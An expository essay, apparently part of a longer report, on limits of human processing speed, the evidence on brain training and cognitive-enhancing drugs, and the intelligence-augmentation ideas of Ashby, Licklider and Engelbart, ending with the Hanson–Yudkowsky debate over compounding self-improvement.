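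The theories predict different mistakes. If memory has four slots, a person weighing six job candidates in her head would forget two of them entirely. If memory is a shared resource, she would remember something about all six but might confuse their salaries. Either way, she can't compare all six in detail without writing anything down.

Working memory can have a small capacity without having a fixed number of slots. Musslick and Cohen describe a model of visual memory in which separate groups of sensory units connect at random to a common pool, which keeps items active after they disappear from view. The pool can store any item, but different items use some of the same units and interfere with each other, which limits how many it can hold at once.

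### How fast people read

The reading speed of 238 words a minute given earlier comes from Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis, *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, which combined 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants. Most adults read non-fiction silently at 175 to 300 words a minute. People read fiction a little faster on average, at 260 words a minute, partly because its words are shorter. They read aloud more slowly, at 183.

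Speed readers understand less of what they read than people reading at a normal pace. In experiments from the 1980s, Just, Carpenter and Masson compared trained speed readers, who read around 700 words a minute, with untrained people who either skimmed at nearly the same pace or read normally. The normal readers understood the most. The speed readers did somewhat better than the skimmers on the gist of easy passages, but not on difficult ones or on details. They could answer a question about a detail only if their eyes had landed on or close to the words that contained it.

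Rayner and colleagues reviewed the evidence on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and concluded that recognizing words and understanding sentences limit reading speed more than eye movements do. This counts against the claim that speed-reading courses teach people to take in whole lines or paragraphs at a glance. Skimming is still useful for deciding which pages to read properly.

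### A day of reports

Suppose a person's assistants send her 500-word reports, and she spends eight hours reading and acting on them without a break. Reading one report at 238 words a minute takes 2.1 minutes. The time for the reply is based on an average typist's speed of 51 words a minute. The other times in this table are deliberately modest assumptions. Each row adds one activity to the row above.

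| Activity | Minutes per report, in total | Reports in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | 2.1 | 228 |
| Recalling the project it concerns (30 seconds) | 2.6 | 184 |
| Deciding what to do (2 minutes) | 4.6 | 104 |
| Typing a 50-word reply (1 minute) | 5.6 | 85 |
| Checking one report in ten closely (20 minutes each) | 7.6 | 63 |

On these assumptions, she can keep up with about eight assistants who each report once an hour. If meetings and breaks take two of her eight hours, the total falls to 47 reports.

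Speed reading would help little. At 700 words a minute she would get through 77 reports instead of 63, and even if she could read instantly she would reach only 87, because the other activities take 5.5 minutes per report. These figures assume that she makes no extra mistakes. The delay from switching tasks, as measured in the laboratory, is 200 milliseconds per report, or about 13 seconds a day for 63 reports, whereas recalling the project takes more than half an hour.

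The result depends most on how much she has to decide and check. If nine reports in ten needed no decision and a one-line summary could reliably identify them, she could oversee several hundred a day. If each report required an hour of checking, she could manage seven or eight.

### Why thought might be serial

Zheng and Meister suggest an evolutionary reason. The earliest nervous systems probably steered small sea animals toward food by following a smell. Such an animal was in only one place and could move in only one direction at a time, so its brain did not need to follow several paths at once. Human thought may have inherited this design and work as a kind of movement through abstract ideas. Zheng and Meister note that memory champions often store a list by imagining a walk through a familiar neighborhood and leaving the items along the way.

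This explains why a brain might have started out serial. It explains less well why the brain stayed serial, given how useful parallel thought would be to a chess player, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that it doesn't identify the circuits responsible. It also applies only to brains, or at most to machines whose designers copied them, because computer programs don't share the brain's evolutionary history.

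The bank-teller explanation is that all tasks have to use the same central stage. Byrne and Anderson (2001) built this into ACT-R/PM, a computer model of the mind in which vision, movement and cognition run in parallel, but each handles its own work serially. The model reproduces the psychological refractory period. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes a looser version, in which two tasks can use the central stage at once but each runs more slowly. Pashler considered the evidence for such sharing weak but did not rule it out.

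This explanation lacks a reason for having only one such stage. Zheng and Meister point to a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many results from experiments on simple decisions. Hundreds of these circuits would fit in a square millimeter of cortex. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, each of which can fly, navigate and court a mate. A shortage of neurons is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Any machine with a single central processor would have the same limit, but its designers could add another processor.

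Musslick and Cohen argue that even a brain with plenty of neurons would do one thing at a time because it learns faster by using the same internal representations for several tasks, and tasks that share representations interfere when they run together. Suppose a neural network that can already name the color of a printed word aloud, or read the word aloud, must now learn to press a button for each word. It can learn this quickly by connecting its existing representation of words to the button-press response.

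The two tasks interfere when the network has to name the color aloud and press the button for the word at the same time. Pressing the button activates the representation of the word, which also connects to speech, so the word "green" in red ink pushes the network toward saying "green" instead of "red." A second representation of words, used only for the button, would prevent this but would take longer to learn. Until the network learns it, it has to do the tasks one at a time.

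Musslick and Cohen report that even modest overlap between tasks can sharply reduce the number a network can run at once, and that the problem grows with the number of processing steps. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) describes a direct trade-off between how fast a network learns and how much it can do in parallel. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) reports that networks tend to develop shared representations on their own when their tasks have a common structure.

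Much of the early work used small networks and artificial tasks. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) found the same tension in deeper networks that controlled a simulated drone. The four tasks were to locate or identify an object from either a GPS location or a camera image. The networks tended to develop shared representations when trained on one task at a time and separate ones when trained on tasks together.

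Whether separate representations are better depends on the penalty for doing tasks one at a time. Ravi and colleagues divide the reward for doing tasks serially by 1 + c, where c is that penalty. If c is 0.25, a serial learner keeps 80 percent of its reward, and faster learning may easily make up for the loss. If c is 1, it keeps only half, and separate representations become more attractive.

This account fits the practice experiments well because training on two tasks together should gradually separate their neural representations and remove the interference. Musslick and Cohen cite evidence that people whose representations separate more also improve more at doing both tasks. Direct evidence that people prefer shared representations early in learning was still unpublished when they wrote. The account explains interference between tasks, but not why a single task should run at ten bits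 per second.

Unlike the evolutionary explanation, this one could apply to any system that learns, including an AI model. But Ravi and colleagues define multitasking as doing several tasks in a single pass through one network. Someone with enough hardware can run two copies of a trained network on separate tasks, so the copies keep the benefits of shared representations without interfering with each other. A person has one brain and has to do the tasks one at a time.

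## Whether training or drugs can raise general processing capacity

Premise 2 is that nobody can raise the speed of a person's core reasoner by much. Practice clearly makes people faster at typing, chess and most other things they practice, but premise 2 depends on whether it also raises a limit that applies to everything else they do.

Psychologists distinguish two ways that practice can carry over to other tasks. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that resemble the practiced one, such as remembering lists of words after practicing with lists of letters. Far transfer is improvement on tasks unlike the practiced one, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles after the same practice.

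Only far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones practiced, would be evidence of a higher general limit. If a woman's working memory grew from four chunks to six, she should get better at mental arithmetic, following long sentences and comparing job candidates in her head. A trick for remembering letters would raise only her score with letters.

### From seven digits to eighty-two

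The best-known example of a trick comes from Steve Faloon, a psychology student at Carnegie Mellon University. In May 1978 he began laboratory sessions in which he heard random digits, read out at one per second, and repeated them in order. When he got a list right, the next one was a digit longer, and when he made a mistake, the next was a digit shorter. He started with an ordinary span of seven digits. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He eventually got to 82.

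On the first day Faloon repeated the digits to himself. Over the next three days he set aside one or two groups of three digits and repeated only the rest, which got him to eight or nine digits, and he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day he passed ten, because he had started to treat each group of three or four digits as a single chunk. He was a competitive distance runner and heard the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Since 893 can't be a running time, he remembered it as the age of a very old man, 89.3.

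Chunking alone could not have taken Faloon to 82 digits. Seven chunks of four digits make only 28, and even that is optimistic. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, describe another volunteer, who turned digits into dates, so that 9365342 became September 3, 1965, at 3:42 p.m. After about 100 hours she was stuck at 18 digits, or four chunks, because she was trying to hold all the chunks in mind at once. Faloon decided before each list how he would group the digits. He then stored each chunk at a set place in an outline he knew by heart, with groups inside larger groups, and recalled the chunks by going through the outline in order.

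Nearly all of the list was therefore in his long-term memory. In one test, he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling the digits. This should have made him forget any digits he was silently repeating, but he forgot only the last group.

After Faloon had practiced for three months, the experimenters gave him letters instead of digits. His span fell to about six consonants, and Chase and Ericsson (1979) report no transfer in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*. If practice had enlarged a general store, it would have held letters as well as digits, but Faloon remembered digits by turning them into running times, which he couldn't do with consonants. Even with digits, his span fell by about a fifth when the experimenters chose lists that he couldn't turn into running times. A second runner learned Faloon's method and reached 68 digits, and his span for letters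 didn't grow either. Chase and Ericsson concluded that a person can reliably hold three or four units in short-term memory, however much they practice.

Faloon went from remembering about 23 bits per list to about 272. But he still took the digits in at one per second, or 3.3 bits per second, and he usually rehearsed for another 30 seconds to two minutes before he answered. The experimenters set that pace, so it wasn't his maximum speed. Still, the tenfold gain was in how much he could remember, and remembering more took him more time.

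### Training working memory

Later researchers looked for exercises that would strengthen working memory itself and leave less room for tricks. In the most famous, the dual n-back task, a person watches a square jump around a screen while hearing a series of letters, and presses a key whenever the position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. The program raises n as the person improves. Because the items to remember change every few seconds, a memorized outline like Faloon's helps little.

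In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) reported that this exercise raised fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They improved more than untrained people on tests of abstract patterns, and those who trained longer gained more. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that training accounted for 7 percent of the variation in intelligence scores. This looked like far transfer, since the patterns in the test had nothing in common with squares and letters. But some volunteers took a different intelligence test from others, which weakens the comparison between longer and shorter training.

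The larger problem is that the control groups were passive, meaning their members took the tests twice and did nothing in between. This corrects for people's tendency to score better the second time they take a test, but not for their expectations. Someone who has spent weeks on a demanding exercise expects to do better and may try harder, while someone who has only come back for the same test may be bored. An active control group does a different exercise for the same number of hours, so both groups have reason to expect a benefit.

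Expectations may strongly affect the results of training studies. In *Placebo Effects in Cognitive Training* (2016), Foroughi and colleagues recruited students with two different flyers. One advertised a study of brain training and cognitive enhancement, and the other offered course credit for taking part in a study. Both groups did the same hour of working-memory training. Afterward, the students who had answered the brain-training flyer gained the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others gained nothing. An hour of practice is very unlikely to have enlarged anyone's working memory, though the flyers may have attracted different kinds of people.

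Studies with active controls mostly failed to repeat the result of Jaeggi and colleagues. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), young adults did 20 sessions of either dual n-back or tracking moving objects, while a third group did no training. Both trained groups got much better at their own exercise and were still better six months later. Neither improved more than the untrained group on any other test, including those of fluid intelligence, reading and working memory.

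Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, compared dual n-back training with processing speed exercises. Their 57 volunteers, aged 30 to 60, trained at home for five weeks. The researchers found no improvement in working memory, fluid intelligence or processing speed. The processing speed result is the most relevant to premise 2, because some of the volunteers had spent the five weeks practicing speed.

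Small studies like these can miss small effects. *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (Owen and colleagues, 2010) reports a much larger study, in which 11,430 viewers of a BBC science program practiced online for six weeks. One group practiced reasoning and planning, and a second practiced memory, attention and arithmetic with games like those in commercial products. A control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at whatever they practiced, but the researchers found no transfer even to closely related tests. Digit span rose by three hundredths of a digit in the second group and by two tenths in the control group. Owen and colleagues calculated that, at the second group's rate, it would take almost four years of training to remember one more digit.

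Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training. The effect was about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like the trained ones, about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks and less than 0.1 on measures related to intelligence. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 points. If people mainly learn the task, one would expect the effect to shrink this steeply as the tests become less like the training.

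The measured benefit of working memory training also depends on the control group. According to *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017), adults gained 0.10 standard deviations in nonverbal ability in studies with active controls and 0.20 in studies with passive (untreated) controls, equivalent to 1.5 and 3 IQ points. For n-back training, the gains were 0.15 and 0.26 standard deviations.

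Even the lower figures may be too high. The five largest effects all came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one test of nonverbal ability. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose. Training can hardly have lowered the control group's scores, so the drop was probably due to chance.

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined existing meta-analyses of working-memory training, video games, music lessons and chess. They found near transfer from working-memory training. Far transfer was small, and it fell to zero once they corrected for placebo effects and publication bias.

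In *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016) examined the many studies that the brain-training industry and its supporters cite in its favor. They found plenty of evidence that people improve on the tasks they practice, but little evidence that they improve on distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies met all the standards that the reviewers considered essential.

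### The ACTIVE trial

The strongest case for wider benefits comes from a trial called ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly). In 1998 and 1999 its researchers randomly assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over to one of four groups. Three groups each trained one skill (memory, reasoning or speed of processing) in up to ten sessions over five to six weeks, and the fourth received no training. In speed training, people searched for objects on a computer screen while dividing their attention, and the displays became briefer and more complex as people improved. The researchers also randomly chose some of those who had finished at least eight sessions to receive booster sessions one and three years later.

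Right after training, 87 percent of the speed group had reliably improved on tests of speed, and the group was still ahead ten years later. Supporters of speed training report much broader gains. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* (2025) lists 48 percent fewer at-fault car crashes among these gains.

*A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports that, ten years after the training, people in the speed group had developed dementia at a rate 29 percent lower than the control group's (a hazard ratio of 0.71). The 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.50 to 0.998, so it barely excluded 1, which would mean no difference.

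In February 2026, Coe, Miller and colleagues extended the follow-up to 20 years in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*. They matched 2,021 of the participants to claims from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Over that period, 48.7 percent of the control group were diagnosed with dementia, compared with 43.6 percent of the speed group. The hazard ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.05, so the difference could be due to chance. The memory and reasoning groups did about as well as the speed group, at 44.8 and 44.4 percent.

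The headlines about speed training and dementia came from a subgroup who received both the training and booster sessions. Their hazard ratio for dementia was 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) compared with the control group. For people who had speed training without boosters, it was 1.01. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) opens with the result for the boosted group.

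Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, told the Science Media Centre that this comparison has limited validity. The boosted group contained only people who had managed at least eight sessions, while the control group contained everyone, including people too ill to have done so. The trial's figures support him. Among trained people, 52 percent of those who didn't finish eight sessions later received a diagnosis, compared with 43 percent of those who did. Leurent also objected that the researchers had compared six subgroups without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive.

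One comparison avoids the first objection, because people who finished eight sessions of speed training were randomly assigned to be offered boosters or not. Those offered boosters had a hazard ratio of 0.81 compared with the others (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.00), which is suggestive but right at the edge of significance. The published analysis plan also didn't mention boosters. Coe and colleagues describe this as an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial from the start. One member of the team owns stock in the company that sells the training.

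Even if speed training with boosters does delay dementia, it may work by slowing a decline in old age, which wouldn't show that a healthy 30-year-old can train herself to think faster. The reduction in crashes looks more like far transfer, but driving calls for much the same skill as the exercise, noticing something at the edge of view while attending to something else. The trainers also discussed driving with the speed group. In 2019, Gross, Rebok and Boot, two of whom worked on ACTIVE, wrote that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or to everyday functioning.

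Brain imaging has begun to suggest how speed training might work. The 2025 paper that lists the training's benefits reports a trial called INHANCE, in which researchers scanned the brains of healthy older adults before and after ten weeks of training. The scans measured a protein that nerve cells use to store acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention and memory. In the trained group, the protein rose by 2.3 percent in one brain region. Such a change could help an aging brain, but we can't tell from it whether anyone's processing limit rose.

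### Drugs

Healthy people who take drugs to think better most often use methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, prescribed for excessive sleepiness. Repantis and colleagues published an early meta-analysis of both in 2010. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) cites it for a very large effect of methylphenidate, 1.4 standard deviations. That effect was on memory, and *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* notes that the same analysis found no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, which includes planning and self-control.

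A later, larger analysis found much smaller effects. *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of people who weren't short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall and methylphenidate by 0.21. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Amphetamine, also commonly used as a study aid, had no significant effect.

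*The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015) reports that the benefit of methylphenidate and amphetamine for learning shows up mainly when people are tested after a delay. The drugs may therefore help the brain store what it has already taken in. A student could remember more of a lecture the next day without having followed it any faster. Modafinil has clearer benefits for people who haven't slept, but it only brings them closer to their normal level.

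People may also mistake feeling better for thinking better. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, volunteers took a range of doses and reported greater wellbeing, but their scores on a broad set of tests didn't improve. Many already scored nearly perfectly on the attention tests, so those tests could not have detected much improvement.

Harder tasks avoid this problem. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. An obvious method is to keep adding the item with the highest value per kilogram, but it can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one 6-kilogram item is worth $66, and two 5-kilogram items are worth $50 each. The 6-kilogram item has the highest value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others.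 The best choice is the two 5-kilogram items, worth $100 together.

In each of four sessions at least a week apart, forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 solved eight such problems twice. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in different sessions, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they were taking. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem than they did on the placebo, and moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times. Dextroamphetamine had similar effects, while modafinil's effects on time and moves were too small to distinguish from chance.

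Despite the extra work, people were no more likely to find the best solution, and the value of the knapsacks they submitted fell slightly. The average gain in value per move dropped on all three drugs. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because anyone who keeps trying after finding a good solution will make moves that gain nothing. But the first full knapsack people put together was also worse, sharing fewer items with the best solution, and persistence can't explain that. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people's choices more random.

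The people who gained most per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who gained least tended to rise above it. Chance alone would weaken the link between a person's results in two sessions, but not reverse it. The drugs changed how long and how hard people worked without improving their decisions. These were single doses at the high end of the clinical range, so people who take lower doses regularly might respond differently.

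### What long practice and education change

Most of these trials lasted weeks, and they measured test scores instead of bits per second. A few weeks may be too short to change a general limit, but education lasts for years. In 2013 Ritchie and colleagues studied two groups of Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took further tests in old age. Among people with the same childhood score, those with more schooling had higher IQ scores at 70 or 79 but were no faster on tests of processing speed, such as reaction time. The comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that years of study can improve reasoning without speeding up basic processing.

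People can still become much more capable within a field. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, argue that experts acquire skills that "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity and sequential processing." Faloon did this with running times, and chess masters do it with familiar groups of pieces. An accountant who has read a thousand balance sheets may read no more words per minute than a trainee, but she recognizes at once which three lines matter. She has to read a report on bridge design as slowly as any other beginner.

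## The intelligence-augmentation program and the dispute over whether its gains compounded

Intelligence augmentation is the program of raising human problem-solving ability with tools, methods and training. It doesn't depend on speeding up a person's thinking, which training and drugs may be unable to do. Three texts from 1956 to 1962 set out its main ideas. The last also proposed that toolmakers use each improvement to speed up the next. If that worked well enough, the gains would compound, and a fixed limit on human thought would matter much less than premise 3 implies.

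### Problem solving as selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, began with muscles. The Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves for heavy work, but the real advance came when Watt's steam engine drew on power from outside the body. By the 1950s a workman could control a thousand horsepower while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. (The number is only a figure of speech, since IQ scores rank people against one another.)

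Ashby argued that ideas are easy to have but hard to choose among. If each molecule's left or right turn after a collision is read as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimeter of air spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than 100,000 times a second. They spell out false equations just as often. A child who learns mathematics becomes more selective and less productive because she stops writing the false ones.

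A person can amplify selection by choosing something that will make further selections. A gardener who picks one of four sieves makes a two-bit choice. If the sieve then sorts 10,000 lumps of soil and stone, and each is as likely to stay in as to fall through, it makes 10,000 one-bit selections. In Ashby's own numerical example, a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection when he decides to call Green. His secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding Green's number among 50,000 in the directory.

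The secretary is a weaker example than the sieve because she can find the number only if her employer gives her a name, which singles out one entry in 50,000 and so carries 15.6 bits to her. The sieve gets its extra information from the stones. Ashby's essay *What is an intelligent machine?* (reposted in 2018) gives the general rule that selection can be better than chance only as a result of information received and processed. An amplifier therefore needs a source of information besides its user.

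Ashby proposed making selection automatic by connecting the thing one wants to change to a machine that keeps making random changes until certain conditions hold. In his Homeostat, a small device of this kind, four needles had to settle at the center. When they didn't, it tried new settings from about 300,000 that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers without knowing which would work. For an economy, the conditions might be fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year.

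Blind search can take impossibly long. A problem with 1,000 parts and 100 possible settings for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If a searcher can settle each part separately, the search takes only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial per second. Ashby believed that social and economic problems often divide at least partly in this way, though he admitted that the question needed more study.

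The user of such a machine does little except name the conditions. But many societies nobody would want to live in meet all three of Ashby's conditions, so somebody has to examine the machine's result and add the ones that were missing.

### Licklider's record of his own time

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people and computers to work on problems together, because people often can't state a problem fully until they have started to solve it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he describes tracking his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 percent of what he counted as thinking time went to getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as they were finished. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two had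 measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make them comparable, then found what he wanted in a few seconds.

If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, Amdahl's law would have limited the speedup on the same problems to 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times. But Licklider also found, to his embarrassment, that he had chosen what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it involved, so a faster tool would probably have led him to harder problems. His informal record covers only himself, and he said he hoped it wasn't typical but feared it was.

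His proposed division of labor follows from the record. People would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results, while computers would search, calculate, plot and simulate between decisions. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many parallel internal channels, and computers as fast and accurate but limited to one or a few elementary operations at a time.

The computers of 1960 had enough throughput for this, but the latency was far too high. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The computer calculates the answer in 47 seconds the following week, after the battle is over. Licklider also thought a large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person, and expected many people to share it.

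Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) notes that augmentation may therefore be a temporary stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth thinking about.

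### Engelbart's system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to redesign people's working habits along with their machines. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treats a person at work as one part of a system called H-LAM/T, short for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as a pencil or a computer. Language covers the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the words for them. Methodology is the procedures a person follows, and training enables the person to use the other three.

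Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier" and at first rejected it, because he did not plan to make anyone's brain more intelligent. He later accepted it on the understanding that the whole system has the amplified intelligence. He acknowledged that a person can affect the world only through limited motor channels, but he thought it unlikely that native intelligence was what held people back. He saw no reason why their effectiveness shouldn't improve as much as personal travel had since the days of horses and sailboats, and a jet airliner is more than ten times as fast as a galloping horse.

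Engelbart expected large gains because people build large tasks out of smaller ones, so a change to a small task can alter the larger ones that depend on it. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like sensor that copies any line the writer sweeps it over. Copying a line is a minor skill, but a writer who can do it easily can write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterward. This easier drafting in turn makes it practical to keep and reuse files of notes.

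Nielsen (2015), in slides for a discussion of the report, gives the writing program Scrivener as a modern example. It keeps research notes and draft text in separate places and makes it easy to jump between them. Writers with good habits could always do this by hand, but the program makes the habit hard to avoid. Nielsen also thinks Engelbart left out commitment, which may matter more than tools, since a deeply committed person with bad tools often achieves more than an uncommitted one with excellent tools.

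### A brick tied to a pencil

Engelbart suspected that the tools people use for writing and drawing affect how they think. He and his colleagues made an existing tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick, rather than trying to picture what a better tool would change. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise than ordinary handwriting or typing. Anyone who hurried had to write larger, and writing a passage twice tired the hand and arm.

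He then asked how a civilization would have developed if every pencil handled like this. Businesses and governments would have kept different records, and fewer people would have worked through long calculations or careful written arguments. He took this as some intuitive support for his hypothesis.

The test with a pencil tied to a brick shows that a bad tool can do a great deal of harm, but it provides little evidence of how much good a better one would do. Suppose writing takes a fifth of a job's time. A pencil ten times slower makes the whole job take 2.8 times as long, whereas one ten times faster shortens it by only 18 percent. Engelbart expected the larger gains to come from new ways of working, which the test couldn't measure.

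### Tools for building tools

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers because programs are easy to test and programmers were already used to computers. Most importantly, the researchers were programmers themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would help them build the next one. He called this the regenerative feature of the plan. A group of four to six people would work on improving at the programming their own research required. A later group would turn the results into systems for the outside world.

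He had once favored running controlled experiments from the start, but now advised against it. He expected that if the tools worked, the improvement would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If it wasn't obvious after a year or so, the group could become more scientific. This approach got the work moving, but it also makes it hard to say now how much faster the group worked because of its own tools.

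In 1968 Engelbart showed about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco a working system his group had built. It had interactive text, hypertext links, video conferencing and the mouse, one of several pointing devices the group had tested. Engelbart and Ruilifson (1999), in *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, recall that the laboratory used the system to develop the system itself and to keep a shared, constantly updated record of that work.

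They recall that the 1968 version had 512 single-keystroke commands, and that people who used it 12 to 14 hours a day knew them all. A choice among 512 commands carries up to nine bits, about twice as much as a random letter, though the real figure would be lower because people use some commands far more than others.

The mouse, hypertext and video conferencing spread across the world, but the large command vocabulary and the keyset did not. The keyset was a small one-handed keyboard on which the user pressed several keys at once. According to the notes to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, it never became as popular as other parts of the system. The parts that spread were mostly those a beginner could use in a few minutes.

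Engelbart regarded this as a failure. He said in 1998 that no gadget had ever made a real difference until people's habits and methods adapted to it. His former colleague complained that easy-to-use graphical interfaces had "ruined innovation in this whole field." Their criticism is fair for people who use one program all day, because a month of training would soon save them more time than it took. But someone who opens the program twice a week would forget most of the 512 commands. People adopted many of the artifacts in Engelbart's system but much less of its methodology and training, so his proposal never got a full test outside the laboratory.

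### Hanson's question

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating whether a single self-improving AI could quickly overtake everyone else. Hanson had imagined a company whose tools improve one another so fast that it more or less takes over the world. He pointed out that Engelbart had come closer to trying this than anyone else he knew.

Engelbart seemed to have everything a team would need to pull far ahead of others. Soon after the arrival of the century's most powerful invention, the computer, he understood that computer tools could improve one another and foresaw what many of them would look like. He led a skilled team for years, and its system worked. Hanson noted that Engelbart never suggested he might take over the world. But if these conditions weren't enough, Hanson asked, what odds of pulling far ahead should anyone have given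 the team at the time? He implied that the odds should have been low and that a self-improving AI deserves similar doubt.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the most important part of the work. A writer who can cut and paste doesn't have to struggle with a typewriter, but she still has to think of good sentences and arguments, and the parts of her brain that do this are no better than before. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labor of writing lay in the typing, a tool that he expected to raise output by 20 percent would raise it by only 2 percent.

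The gain that matters for compounding is smaller still, because it includes only improvements that help people make further improvements. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to further improvements k times its size, an initial gain g grows to

g(1 + k + k² + …) = g / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. With k at 0.2, an initial gain of 20 percent ends up as 25 percent and the process dies out. With k at 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A program that speeds up other programs can illustrate a k of zero. Run on its own code, it may become 50 percent faster, but it is no better at finding improvements, so a second run gains nothing. Yudkowsky thought that k for Engelbart's tools was far below 1.

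He also argued that a small team gets most of its technology from the rest of the world. If it makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. That gain isn't enough to win against a thousand times as many brains. But more people don't guarantee better tools. Yudkowsky cited the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which 43 people discussed for over a year to produce a couple of hundred lines of unimpressive code.

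### Whether computing compounded

Some readers of the exchange objected that Engelbart's idea had worked, although many other people had carried it out. Engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next, and nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without existing computers. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so the number on a leading chip had grown almost a millionfold in under 40 years, doubling about every two years.

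Yudkowsky granted that the computer mouse had spread around the world and that humanity was growing explosively compared with other species. But this process was gradual and spread through the whole economy, whereas the dispute was about whether one machine in a basement could race ahead of human society.

The history fits Hanson's expectation that a small team with self-improving tools won't leave everyone else behind, but it doesn't show why. Engelbart's group published its ideas and demonstrated them in public, and he planned from the start to pass improved tools to the outside world. A group that gives its tools away can't keep a lead, however much the tools help. Engelbart also called himself a very poor organizer. The group's failure to pull ahead is therefore weak evidence that its tools did little to help it make better ones.

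The chip example makes a k near zero hard to believe for computing as a whole, but it doesn't show k's true value, because the number of engineers and the money spent on chips also grew. Steady doubling could come from tools that greatly improve toolmaking, or from tools that help a little in an industry that keeps hiring.

Yudkowsky's explanation depends on how much of the work takes place in the head. Licklider recorded that 85 percent of his time went to work outside it. Yudkowsky's factor of ten was an illustration, and he admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. Both could be right about different kinds of work. Plotting a graph by hand is nearly all preparation, while most of the effort in writing an argument goes into the reasoning. By Amdahl's law, further improvements to the tools add less as computers take over the plotting.

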